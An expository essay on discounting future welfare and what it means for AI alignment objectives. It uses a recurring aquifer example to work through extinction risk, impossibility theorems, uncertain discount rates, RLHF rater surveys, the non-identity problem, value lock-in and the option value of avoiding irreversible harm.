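Greaves reports a further argument from Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century, with a life worth 100 units of welfare, or in the next, with a life worth 101, and nobody else would be affected. It seems better for her to live later. But with δ = 1% per year, the planner counts the later life as worth only about 37 units, and so prefers the earlier one. Pure time preference can therefore favour an outcome that is worse for Sarah and no better for anyone else.

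Discounting future welfare also leads to odd judgements about the past. If the same discounting applies to the past, then at a rate of δ = 1% a year, a death a thousand years ago was about 21,000 times as bad as a death today. If it applies only to the future, people will regret decisions without learning anything new. A town that uses a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and drains its aquifer can foresee that its residents in year 150, looking back without discounting, will count 10 units gained and 51 lost. Greaves considers this regret less troubling than a reversal of plans, because nobody can go back and undo the decision.

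### Extinction risk

The least controversial reason for a positive δ is that later people may never exist. Greaves notes that Stern's 0.1% represents this risk, not pure time preference. That rate implies about a 90% chance that humanity survives the next hundred years. This forecast can change with new evidence or if people act to make extinction less likely.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates extinction risk from the risk of individual death. In its model, each person faces a yearly probability m of dying and humanity faces a yearly probability M of extinction. A selfish person weights consumption in year t by (1−m)^t(1−M)^t, because either event would end that person's life. For a family line or a society, births can replace deaths, and if they do so exactly, the weight is (1−M)^t.

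Suppose a person's annual risk of death from causes other than extinction is 1.25%, which gives an average life of 80 years, and the annual risk of human extinction is 0.1%. A selfish person then gives year 100 26% of the weight of the present, while a society of constant size gives it 90%. A designer who copies an individual's discount rate into a social objective therefore includes the risk of individual death, which society doesn't face. Other versions of the model give later years more weight if the population is growing, or add impatience because children carry only half of a parent's genes. Extinction risk increases impatience in all of them.

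Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. If each year of survival is worth 1 unit and the annual extinction risk is M, the expected total is 1/M, or 1,000 units at M = 0.1%. Permanently halving that risk adds another 1,000. At M = 1%, the expected total is 100 units, and halving the risk adds only another 100. The more dangerous world gains less from the same proportional reduction because the remaining risk will probably destroy what the reduction saved.

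The paradox depends on the danger being permanent. Suppose humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction this year and 0.1% a year afterwards. Removing this year's danger is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units, compared with 10 units if the danger were 1%. The larger a temporary danger is, the stronger the reason to prevent it. The paradox is a mathematical result about rational impatience and doesn't by itself show that fear of extinction has made anyone less willing to pay for prevention.

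In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers an example in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. If η = 1, it is optimal to use AI for about 40 years, with roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2 or more, the optimal risk falls to a few per cent or less, because extra consumption adds little to the welfare of people who are already rich, and they would still lose everything in an extinction. A high η therefore makes a planner more cautious about extinction, even though it makes the same planner less protective of the aquifer.

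The example changes if AI also cures diseases. Living people may then accept a much higher risk of extinction, because they are trading one risk to their lives against another. People not yet born would gain less, since many of them would have lived anyway if humanity had avoided extinction. How much weight we give future generations therefore matters more here than when we compare lives with income.

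Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death. American policymakers often value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. The right amount to spend also depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even with no weight on future generations, because the danger falls within the lifetimes of people alive now. Even a 5% discount rate would reduce the weight of a death ten years away by only 39%. Giving weight to future generations increases the benefit of prevention.

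### Sacrifice, special duties and improbable futures

Without pure time preference, the present might have to sacrifice almost everything for the future. Greaves cites a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which people would have to save over two thirds of their income. A simple model in which output is proportional to capital shows how such numbers arise. If capital earns a return ρ, the optimal share of income to save is (1 − δ/ρ)/η. With no pure time preference (δ = 0) and η = 1.5, this share is two thirds. If the return is 5%, reducing the share to 20% would require δ = 3.5%.

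Greaves notes that this objection is stronger than the familiar complaint that utilitarianism asks rich people to give too much to the poor, because here the sacrifice would benefit people richer than those making it. One reply is to choose a higher η. In the simple economy, η = 3 reduces the optimal saving rate to one third without any pure time preference. Expecting more technical progress can also lower that rate.

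Cowen and Parfit reply that valuing future welfare equally doesn't commit anyone to maximising total welfare. A government could limit the sacrifices it asks of people now and still count later harms in full. Such a limit would address the objection more directly than a discount would. A positive δ makes the town less willing to give up two thirds of its income, but also less willing to spend a trivial sum to prevent a disaster in year 300.

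Arrow also defended discounting as permissible partiality. People may give their own children more weight than strangers, so perhaps a generation may favour itself and its near descendants. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticise Stern for ignoring this tradition of partiality, which they trace to David Hume. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers agree on a zero rate partly because they have neglected reasons of partiality.

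Mogensen discusses Parfit's objection that special relationships give no reason to discount grave harms. A parent may spend money on their child's education even if the money could have helped a stranger more, but may not poison the stranger's well to pay for it. Draining an aquifer looks more like poisoning the well if it takes water that later residents need and have an equal right to.

Parfit also argued that a discount based on partiality should level off, because we owe something even to complete strangers. Suppose the town's concern halves with each generation of 25 years. The loss of the aquifer then has a weight of about 2.3, less than the 10 units, so the town drains it. But if concern never falls below 10% of its present level, the losses outweigh the 10 units by year 200. Partiality therefore supports some discounting, but it supports a constant discount rate only if concern for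 distant people can shrink towards zero.

Another worry is that without discounting, tiny chances of enormous benefits would dominate every decision. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^16 lives in a thousand years. Its expected benefit is 10 million lives, so an undiscounted planner would choose it over saving a million people today for certain. At δ = 1% per year, the discounted expected benefit is only about 480 lives, so the planner would save the million people today.

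Discounting is a strange way to deal with tiny probabilities. It would hardly affect the tiny chance if it concerned next year, and it would also count the certain deaths of 10 million people in a thousand years as only 480. A planner could instead ignore chances below some threshold, or limit how much any outcome can count. These rules have serious problems of their own, but they don't reduce the weight of a certain harm just because it is far in the future.

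### Infinitely many generations

The mathematical case for discounting rests on assumptions about how to rank endless sequences of consumption, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans set out in a 1960 paper. He assumed that there is a best and a worst sequence, that some change in the first period affects the ranking, and that small changes in consumption never make the ranking jump. He also assumed that the rankings of first-period consumption and of later consumption don't depend on each other. Finally, he assumed that if two sequences have the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.

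Koopmans proved, without assuming impatience, that any ranking with these properties must show it in at least some cases, preferring to have the better of two outcomes first. Under a stronger assumption of independence between periods, the ranking must have the familiar form Σ γ^t u(c_t), with γ below 1.

In a 1965 paper, Peter Diamond proved that no complete and consistent ranking of sequences of generations' welfare can meet three conditions together. The ranking must treat generations equally, so that swapping the welfare of two generations makes no difference. It must rank a sequence higher if at least one generation gains and none loses. It must also be continuous, meaning that it never jumps when every generation's welfare changes by a tiny amount.

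Diamond's proof assumes impartiality only for swaps among finitely many generations. Extending impartiality to rearrangements of infinitely many generations produces a contradiction even without continuity. For example, the welfare sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … is better for the first generation than 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and worse for nobody, so it should be better overall. But both sequences contain infinitely many zeros and ones, so rearranging the generations turns one into the other, which would make them equally good.

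These theorems don't show that later people matter less. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete ranking can treat generations equally if it doesn't have to meet the original continuity condition. Greaves also reports the reply that humanity won't last forever, so paradoxes about endless futures may be irrelevant to real policy. Even if they are relevant, any positive δ satisfies the theorems, as the economist Partha Dasgupta points out. A rate of 10^(−100)% a year would be enough, and it wouldn't justify draining the aquifer.

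Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a criterion in the 1990s that gives separate weight to the long run. She required that the near future alone should not settle every comparison, and neither should the distant future. When welfare settles down to a limit, a simple version of her criterion is

λ · Σ γ^t u_t + (1−λ) · lim u_t,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The first term is a discounted sum, and the second is the level of welfare that the town approaches in the long run.

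At γ = 0.95, draining the aquifer raises the first term by 9.88 before weighting and lowers the second by 1, so the town preserves the aquifer only if λ is below about 9%. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1−γ, to make it an average per year, raises that threshold to 67%. The criterion guarantees the long run some weight, but someone still has to choose λ, and the effect of that choice depends on how the discounted sum is scaled.

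The criterion can also lead to endless postponement. Suppose the town can overuse its water for as long as it likes, and the supply recovers fully once it stops. Another year of overuse increases the discounted sum and leaves the long-run limit unchanged, provided the town stops eventually. Stopping a year later is therefore always better, so there is no best date to stop. If the town never stops, it loses the long-run benefit the criterion was meant to protect.

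### When the right rate is uncertain

Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that a planner who is unsure of the discount rate should average the discount factors, not the rates. If Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5% were equally likely to be right, for example, the planner would average the discount factors those two rates imply.

| Years from now | Weight at 1.4% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate |
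|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.952 | 0.969 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.614 | 0.742 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.008 | 0.128 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 0.062 | 0.00006 | 0.031 | 1.8% |

The equivalent rate falls over time because the higher rate soon contributes almost nothing to the weight given to future welfare. Nearly all of that weight then comes from the possibility that the lower rate is right, so the equivalent rate approaches 1.4% over very long periods.

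Whether we average the rates or the discount factors makes a large difference to the aquifer. Averaging the two rates gives 3.2%, at which the discounted loss is 1.4 units. Averaging the discount factors gives a loss of 9.1 units, just below the 10 units gained by draining it. The town should preserve the aquifer if the probability that 1.4% is the right rate exceeds about 55%.

Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that Weitzman's conclusion reverses if a planner instead averages the future value of money invested today. The equivalent rate then rises with the time horizon, to about 4.3% at 100 years in this example. Later work by both economists resolves the conflict by accounting for how much people value extra consumption in each scenario, and supports a declining rate when uncertainty about growth or returns persists. Averaging over moral disagreement about δ is harder to justify, because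 δ isn't a fact that later observations could reveal.

### Discount factors in definitions of alignment

In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) use the same discounted sum as reinforcement learning to express a version of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. They say reasonable people can disagree about the discount factor, the value of outcomes, and the probabilities of reaching them. They doubt that moral value should be discounted, but say that discounting is difficult to avoid in practice because distant consequences are hard to predict.

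Card and Smith's examples show that an objective can discount the future without containing an explicit discount factor, γ. Common fairness tests for a lending algorithm compare approval or error rates between groups. Card and Smith point out that these tests measure only a decision's immediate consequences, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. A loan that lets someone start a business counts the same at the moment of approval as one that leads to bankruptcy.

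Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, make discounting part of the definition of alignment. They imagine an AI agent that sets taxes or public spending. The agent is aligned if and only if it always acts to maximise

E[Σ γ^t W(s_(t+1))],

where W combines the utilities of everyone in society in the state s. Depending on the version, W may be an average or the utility of the worst-off person. The factor γ is below 1 because, they write, "humans prefer immediate reward". They also assume that the population and its utilities never change.

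A lower discount factor γ also makes the condition for their mathematical guarantee easier to meet. They prove that an approximately aligned policy exists if the agent's model of society is accurate enough. For a fixed tolerance, the permitted error in the model is proportional to (1−γ)^6, so raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the permitted error 15,625 times smaller. This is a practical reason to prefer a low γ, but it is unrelated to how much later people matter.

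Berdoz and Wattenhofer also propose a safeguard against actions that lead to a state where even the best policy would be unsatisfactory. Suppose the town has 5 units of welfare a year, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.95, and the safeguard requires at least 90. Just after the town drains the aquifer, its discounted future welfare is still 99.9. The total doesn't fall below 90 until year 87, and by then nobody can put the water back.

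In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya, Turan and colleagues want powerful systems to follow the "will of humanity", meaning people's considered preferences about possible futures. Their main formula adds up how well each future state is expected to match that will, without discounting later times. An appendix gives a more flexible formula that includes an "impatience factor".

Even without the impatience factor, future people's preferences would still not count, because the main formula evaluates every later state by the will of humanity at the time of the decision. An agent deciding in year 0 therefore evaluates year 100 by the preferences of people alive in year 0.

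Individual impatience only weakly supports either discount factor. A person who takes a smaller payment now instead of a larger one next year bears the consequences of that choice. The choice is no evidence that the person would accept a harm to someone else in year 100, and it isn't consent from the person harmed.

The measured rates would also lead to absurd conclusions. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people's average discount rate was about 33% a year, though the estimate is very uncertain and rates differ widely between settings. At that rate, the town would preserve its aquifer only if the loss exceeded about 6 trillion units a year. Economic models typically use about 5%, so an instruction to copy human impatience doesn't specify a particular γ.

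A democratic argument is more plausible. If citizens consider the matter and decide that later generations should count for less, perhaps a government's AI should respect their decision. But this would be a judgement about other people's welfare, and experiments with delayed payments don't measure such judgements. The argument is also hard to reconcile with an impatience factor based on ordinary behaviour, because Konya and colleagues exclude preferences that show up only in mindless behaviour, such as scrolling through a social network. And if people's stated utilities already give the future less weight, multiplying them by γ discounts the future twice.

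Some proposals set the discount factor γ above 1 to compensate for human short-sightedness. At γ = 1.02, a unit of welfare in year 100 counts as much as about 7 units today, and a unit in year 1,000 counts as much as about 400 million. If welfare stays constant and positive forever, the weighted sum diverges, as it does at γ = 1. Ending the calculation after 250 years makes the sum finite, but the last 50 of those years then get 63% of the weight, and later years get none.

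## Surveys of living people and the absence of future people

A developer who wants to know how much later generations should count can only ask people who are alive now. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how much living people care about later generations. Economists and psychologists have been measuring this since at least the early 1990s. In their results, the weight people give a future life ranges from a small fraction of the weight they give a present one to equal weight.

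### Lives now and lives later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked American households by telephone to choose between two pollution programmes that cost the same. In one version, one programme would save 100 lives now and the other would save 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question changed the terms to favour whichever programme the person had rejected. Other respondents considered delays of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years. The researchers used the answers to estimate how many later lives the median respondent treated as equal to one life today.

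| Delay (years) | Survey | Later lives equal to one today | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | United States, 1991 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | United States, 1991 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | Maryland, 1990 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | Washington, D.C. area, 1991 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | Maryland, 1990 | 44 | 3.8% |

The rate falls as the delay grows, so no single γ fits all five answers. A weight of 1/44 gives people in year 100 very little protection. Even if the weight never fell further, the aquifer's loss of 1 unit a year would take 440 years to outweigh the immediate gain of 10.

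Respondents disagreed a great deal, which the medians don't show. Asked to choose between saving 100 people today and 7,000 people a century from now, 47% chose the 100. But at every delay, about 10% preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

The answers also reflect more than pure time preference. In the Washington survey, Cropper and colleagues asked people who had chosen the present programme both times to explain why. About 32% said that one should live day by day, which sounds like impatience. But 31% said technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15% said the future is uncertain. Someone who expects a cure for cancer by 2090 doesn't believe programme B is needed to save those 200 lives, but may value those lives as highly as any others.

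Respondents with children under 18 at home discounted delays of 25 years or longer at a rate about 1.5 percentage points a year higher than other respondents did, although one might expect parents to give the future more weight. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children.

In 2003 the psychologist Shane Frederick published a survey of 401 people in which he worded the question in several ways. The apparent discount rate varied widely with the wording, and many versions showed no preference for present generations. People who stated how many later lives would make two programmes equally good discounted those lives less than people who chose between two fixed programmes. One possible explanation is that choosing draws attention to the delay, while stating a number draws attention to the lives.

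This matters for RLHF, which also relies on choices. Raters may not show the same effect, because they compare chatbot answers rather than pollution programmes. But a developer who wants to learn how much people value the future has no neutral format for asking them, and whichever format the developer picks will partly determine the answer.

### What experts recommend and what the public says

In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 academics who had published on social discounting. They asked for a social discount rate for public projects with effects more than 100 years away and, separately, for a rate of pure time preference. The median recommended social discount rate was 2%, and 92% of the experts would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Economists' answers in an earlier survey by Martin Weitzman ranged from −3% to 27%.

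Even this much agreement doesn't settle what to do about the aquifer. If its gains and losses are units of consumption, the loss has a weight of 37 at a discount rate of 1%, 7 at 2% and 1.8 at 3%. The town should therefore preserve the aquifer if the rate is 1%, the bottom of the experts' range, and drain it if the rate is 2% or 3%.

The experts' answers on pure time preference gave more weight to later people. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. At 0.5% a year, one life today is worth about 1.6 lives in a century, compared with 44 in the telephone survey. Part of this gap comes from the questions, since Drupp and colleagues asked about pure time preference by itself. The experts are also an unusual group, and some wanted the public to participate in such decisions.

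Recent public surveys often measure how far into the future people's concern extends, but not what they would give up. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, recruited 499 Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Participants rated their moral concern for the present generation and each of the next 50, with a generation defined as 25 years. On average, concern reached zero at generation 28 and stayed there. When asked how many future generations the government should consider when making laws, participants answered 16 on average, or about 400 years.

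These averages describe few people. The answers about moral concern had a standard deviation of 21 generations, close to the maximum of about 25 possible for this scale and mean, so many people must have answered near one end or the other. The scale ran to 50 generations, which may also have encouraged high answers. And someone can care a little about generation 28 and still prefer saving one life today to saving 40 lives in year 100.

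A separate sample of 499 people guessed how other Americans would answer. They guessed that others' moral concern would end at generation 21 instead of 28, and that others would want the government to consider 13 generations instead of 16. This suggests that asking raters to predict what most people would approve of may produce a more short-sighted objective than asking what they think themselves.

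Concern for future generations extends beyond the United States. In *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues report that most people in representative samples from Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China say they care about future generations. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), using data from over 160,000 people, find wide support across countries for responsibility to future generations. Living people seem to care, but it is still unclear how much they would pay.

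### Why honest ratings leave future people out

Even if every rater cares about later generations and answers honestly, the resulting objective may ignore those generations, because raters answer only the question they are given. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF labelers usually judge whether an output meets criteria such as helpfulness or truthfulness, not which outcome they would prefer, all things considered. For example, a rater who compares two guides to drilling a deeper well may correctly mark the clearer one as more helpful without ever being asked whether the town should drill.

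Pooling the ratings creates another problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that training one reward model on many people's comparisons is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, each voter ranks the options and gives each option one point for every option ranked below it.

Suppose a town of 100 people can drain its aquifer, ration the water or leave it alone. Each person ranks the options, giving two points to their first choice and one to their second. If 60 residents rank them in the order above and 40 rank them in the opposite order, draining gets 120 points, rationing 100 and leaving it alone 80. If we add 100 residents of year 100 who rank the options as the 40 do, draining still has 120 points, but rationing has 200 and leaving it alone wins with 280, even though no living resident has changed their ranking.

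Like reward scores, the Borda count doesn't account for how much each person has at stake. To correct for this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest selecting annotators from the people most directly affected by a possible harm, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. But neither approach can include the people most affected by draining the aquifer, because they haven't been born.

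The theory behind adding up preferences doesn't settle who counts either. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a rational social objective must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ. He argued for equal weights by imagining a chooser who is equally likely to turn out to be any of the n people. Later residents get the same weight as everyone else if they are among those n people, but if only people alive today are included, later residents matter only as far as living people care about them. The theorem assumes a fixed list of people, but nobody can write a complete one in advance because the decision itself affects who will be born.

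### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit set out this difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Draining the aquifer would bring farms, jobs and newcomers to the town, and so change who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, there might be nobody in the town who would have existed if the aquifer had not been drained.

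Suppose 1,000 people live in the drained town in year 200, each with a welfare of 5. If the town had preserved the aquifer, a different 1,000 people would have lived there, each with a welfare of 6. If the people in the drained town have lives worth living, draining the aquifer didn't make any of them worse off, because they would otherwise never have existed.

The argument rules out predicting what future people will want and adding their preferences to the total, because which people will exist depends on the option chosen. The people who exist under each option may be glad of the choice that led to their existence. If a planner could ask residents of the town that drained its aquifer whether their ancestors should have preserved it, some might reasonably say no, since they would then never have been born.

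It doesn't follow that draining is acceptable, and Parfit didn't think so. He proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse. This principle applies even if no one would exist in both outcomes. A planner who adds up welfare, as in the Ramsey model, can use it because the sum depends on how many people there are and how well off they are, not on who they are. If the number of people also differs, the comparison is much harder, and philosophers disagree about how to make it.

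Some philosophers also argue that a person with a life worth living can still have a claim to clean water, which earlier people violate by draining the aquifer. On this view, a wrong doesn't have to leave its victim worse off overall. A planner can know that the town's future residents will need water without knowing who they will be.

The non-identity problem doesn't arise for people who already exist. A five-year-old today may be alive in 80 years, and an assistant's bad advice can leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Like future people, she is missing from the preference data, but only because developers don't hire children as raters.

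### Ways to include people who cannot answer

The simplest reply is that living people's concern for the future is enough. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which he defines to include anything people care about, however far in the future. If a developer applies this principle only to living people, later generations still count to the extent that living people care about them. This avoids the non-identity problem because it uses only preferences that exist. But the developer would have to ask people about the future directly, since ordinary ratings barely record their views on it, and the surveys show how unstable the answers might be. Later people would also lose their protection if living people stopped caring, even though they would need water just as much.

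Another option is to appoint representatives. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't overrule them. An AI developer could pay some raters to judge answers on behalf of whoever will live with the consequences. These raters would represent the future residents of a place, not particular individuals, so the non-identity problem needn't rule out this approach.

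The developer would still have to decide how many representatives to appoint. In the Borda example, 20 representatives who want the aquifer left alone produce a three-way tie at 120 points, and a 21st makes their option win. Nothing about the aquifer determines whether there should be 20 or 21, and a number proportional to all future residents would outvote everyone alive on every question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a different arrangement for copyright, in which the owners could veto a use that most people want. A similar veto for future people, limited to permanent losses, would not depend on the number of representatives. But the representatives could misjudge what later people need, and later residents could not vote them out.

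A developer could also use a language model to simulate future stakeholders, for example by prompting it to answer as a resident of the town in 2126. This is inexpensive and may remind raters of consequences they have overlooked. But it is weak evidence of what later people want, because the model learned from text written by people up to now, and its answers may simply reflect how the model itself weighs the present against the future. Nobody can compare those answers with real residents' views for another century, as a developer could with a simulated voter today.

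Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align AI systems not with preferences but with norms that suit each system's role and that all relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on. A norm for assistants might be to point out any permanent loss to third parties before helping to cause it. Like clauses in a developer's constitution, such a norm could protect later people without requiring raters to predict the state of the town in year 100.

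But the main practical argument for this approach doesn't extend to future people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect agreements to hold because self-interested parties benefit from them and lose out by breaking them. Later residents can't offer today's residents anything or punish them for draining the aquifer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that disagreement matters little when an AI system has minimal effects on others, because each party can use its own system. That argument doesn't apply to draining the aquifer, since most of the harm falls on others.

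The moral version of the proposal accounts for future people better. It requires AI systems to follow standards that people could justify to each stakeholder on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Where no actual agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow norms that the parties would hypothetically agree to. A planner can ask whether someone living in a town without water could reasonably reject a rule that allowed draining the supply, without knowing that person's name. But living people would still have to imagine the objection fairly.

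### Whether training on today's values could fix them in place

All of these replies rely on living people's judgement, so a system that follows them may preserve today's mistakes. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study one way this could happen. A language model learns beliefs from its users and repeats them. The users treat the model as an independent source and become more confident in those beliefs, and the model then learns from their increased confidence.

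In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how fast an aquifer refills. At every step, each user combines new noisy measurements with what the AI reports, and the AI combines the users' beliefs. The AI discounts each user's confidence by a factor λ₁, and the users discount the AI's confidence by λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and that nobody does if it is greater.

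The threshold comes from double counting. The AI adds up the confidence it receives from all N − 1 users and sends the total back to them. Each round trip multiplies this recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 users and both trust factors at 0.2, it quadruples every round trip. Evidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to time, so it can never catch up, and early errors become permanent. If both trust factors are 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25 and the recycled confidence shrinks toward zero.

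With 100 users, trust factors only slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows, so the condition may not hold for millions of users. The users in the model also never realise that the AI learned from them, and they have no other way to check facts. Moreover, the theorem concerns a quantity with a true value. How much future people matter may not be that kind of quantity, although the same loop could make people more certain of whatever they already think.

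Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with an opinion taken from posts on a Reddit debating forum. One of the four topics was whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all their opinions. On every topic, their views ended up clustered near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the loop can produce convergence, but not that real users would behave the same way, because the instructions told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and they received no new evidence. Agreement among simulated stakeholders may likewise result from how the simulation works.

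Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree of clusters. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest cluster that contains both concepts in a random pair. It is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, messages confined to a cluster of 1,000 would score 0.5.

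Among concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over the year for GPT-4 users but rose for GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned down on all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, all six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. For the main measure, the p-value was 0.07.

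Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed at the same time as the versions. The data also record what people typed, and people can ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without their values becoming more alike. The study gives a reason to look for lock-in, but it doesn't show that chatbots have locked in anyone's values.

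A developer can reduce the risk by collecting new ratings and revising the norms as people's views change. Later generations could correct today's judgements once they are old enough to rate answers, provided that the models they grew up with haven't shaped what they think. But if the town drains its aquifer now, the residents of year 100 will only be able to rate answers after the water is gone.

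## Why irreversible harm needs separate treatment

People can correct most bad decisions once they know more, but not those that cause permanent loss. A planner that ranks choices only by their average value ignores this difference. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to calculate the value of keeping a choice open, and a variant of the aquifer example shows the calculation.

### The value of waiting

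Suppose draining the aquifer earns the town 10 units, whether the town does it now or in a second period. Water left in the ground will be worth 16 units if the climate turns dry and nothing if cheap desalination arrives. These outcomes are equally likely, and the town will know which one has occurred before the second period starts.

The intact aquifer is worth 8 units on average, so a planner that ignores the coming news drains it for 10. But a town that waits can keep the aquifer if the water is worth 16, and drain it for 10 if the water is worth nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

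½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13.

The extra 3 units are the option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until the town knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in a 1974 paper, and Claude Henry did so independently in the same year. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, because "option value" already referred to a value that depends on people's dislike of risk. The town in this example doesn't mind risk, and it gains because it will make a better decision.

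The whole gain comes from the case in which the town would have regretted draining. If draining looks better on average but the water has a probability p of being worth H, where H is more than 10, the option is worth p(H − 10). How little the water is worth otherwise doesn't matter, because the town would drain it anyway. A small chance of a very large value can therefore matter more than an even chance of a moderate one. If the water has a 1% chance of being worth 900 units and is otherwise worthless, its average worth is 9, so the planner still drains it. The option is then worth 8.9 units, nearly as much as draining.

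Discounting reduces the value of waiting. If the second period is discounted by more than about 23%, waiting is worth less than 10 and the town should drain now. At γ = 0.95 a year, the town would wait up to five years for the answer, and at γ = 0.99 up to 26 years. Discounting therefore caps how much a permanent harm can count and also makes it less worthwhile to find out whether the harm is serious.

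A planner that works out in advance how it would respond to each piece of news reaches 13 without any special term for irreversibility, so adding a bonus of 3 would count the option's value twice. But in RLHF an episode often ends with a single answer, so there is no second period. A rater who prefers "drain" based on today's estimates ignores the value of what the town might learn. A careful rater might prefer "pay for a survey first", but only if one of the answers suggests it.

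### When waiting is a mistake

If the town learns nothing new by the second period, waiting only postpones the choice between 10 and 8. Unreliable news also makes waiting less valuable. Waiting for a survey that is right 80% of the time is worth 11.4 units. If the survey is right 62.5% of the time or less, the town might as well drain the aquifer whatever the survey finds, and the option is worth nothing.

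Some information comes only from acting. A town that wants to know how quickly pumping lowers the water level may have to pump some water. The chance to learn is then a reason to start pumping, though usually on a small scale.

Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that better information doesn't always favour caution when the decision is a matter of degree, such as how much water to pump this year. A town that expects good forecasts may safely keep a smaller reserve, because it can adjust in time. The direction of the effect depends on how the value of an extra unit of reserve varies with the town's later beliefs.

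Delay can also cause a permanent loss. Suppose the town's farms will soon close for good without the water, so that draining in the second period earns only 2 units. Waiting is then worth ½ × 16 + ½ × 2 = 9, and the town should drain now. Climate policy involves a similar conflict, because emissions are hard to undo, but so is spending on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. In the 1990s Charles Kolstad, and separately Alistair and David Ulph, showed that the prospect of learning more can justify cutting emissions less now. An assistant that always recommended waiting would give some people terrible advice, such as a patient with a fast-growing tumour.

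### Agents that learn by trying

The town in these examples knows that draining is permanent, but a learning agent may have to discover what its actions do, usually by trying them. That is dangerous if the environment contains a trap, a state after which the agent can never get as much reward as it could have before.

Theorists often judge a learning agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it collected than a good reference policy would have. The standard guarantee is that average regret per step falls to zero over time. Algorithms achieve this by trying every action often enough to learn which is best, which assumes that good performance later can make up for any mistake. Researchers usually formalize this assumption by supposing that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that someone resets the environment after each episode.

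*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent cannot know in advance which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. One way around this is to judge the agent only on how well it does from its current position. By that standard, an agent in Hell is performing optimally, since every action there is equally bad. An agent that drained the aquifer and then managed the drought perfectly would also count as optimal.

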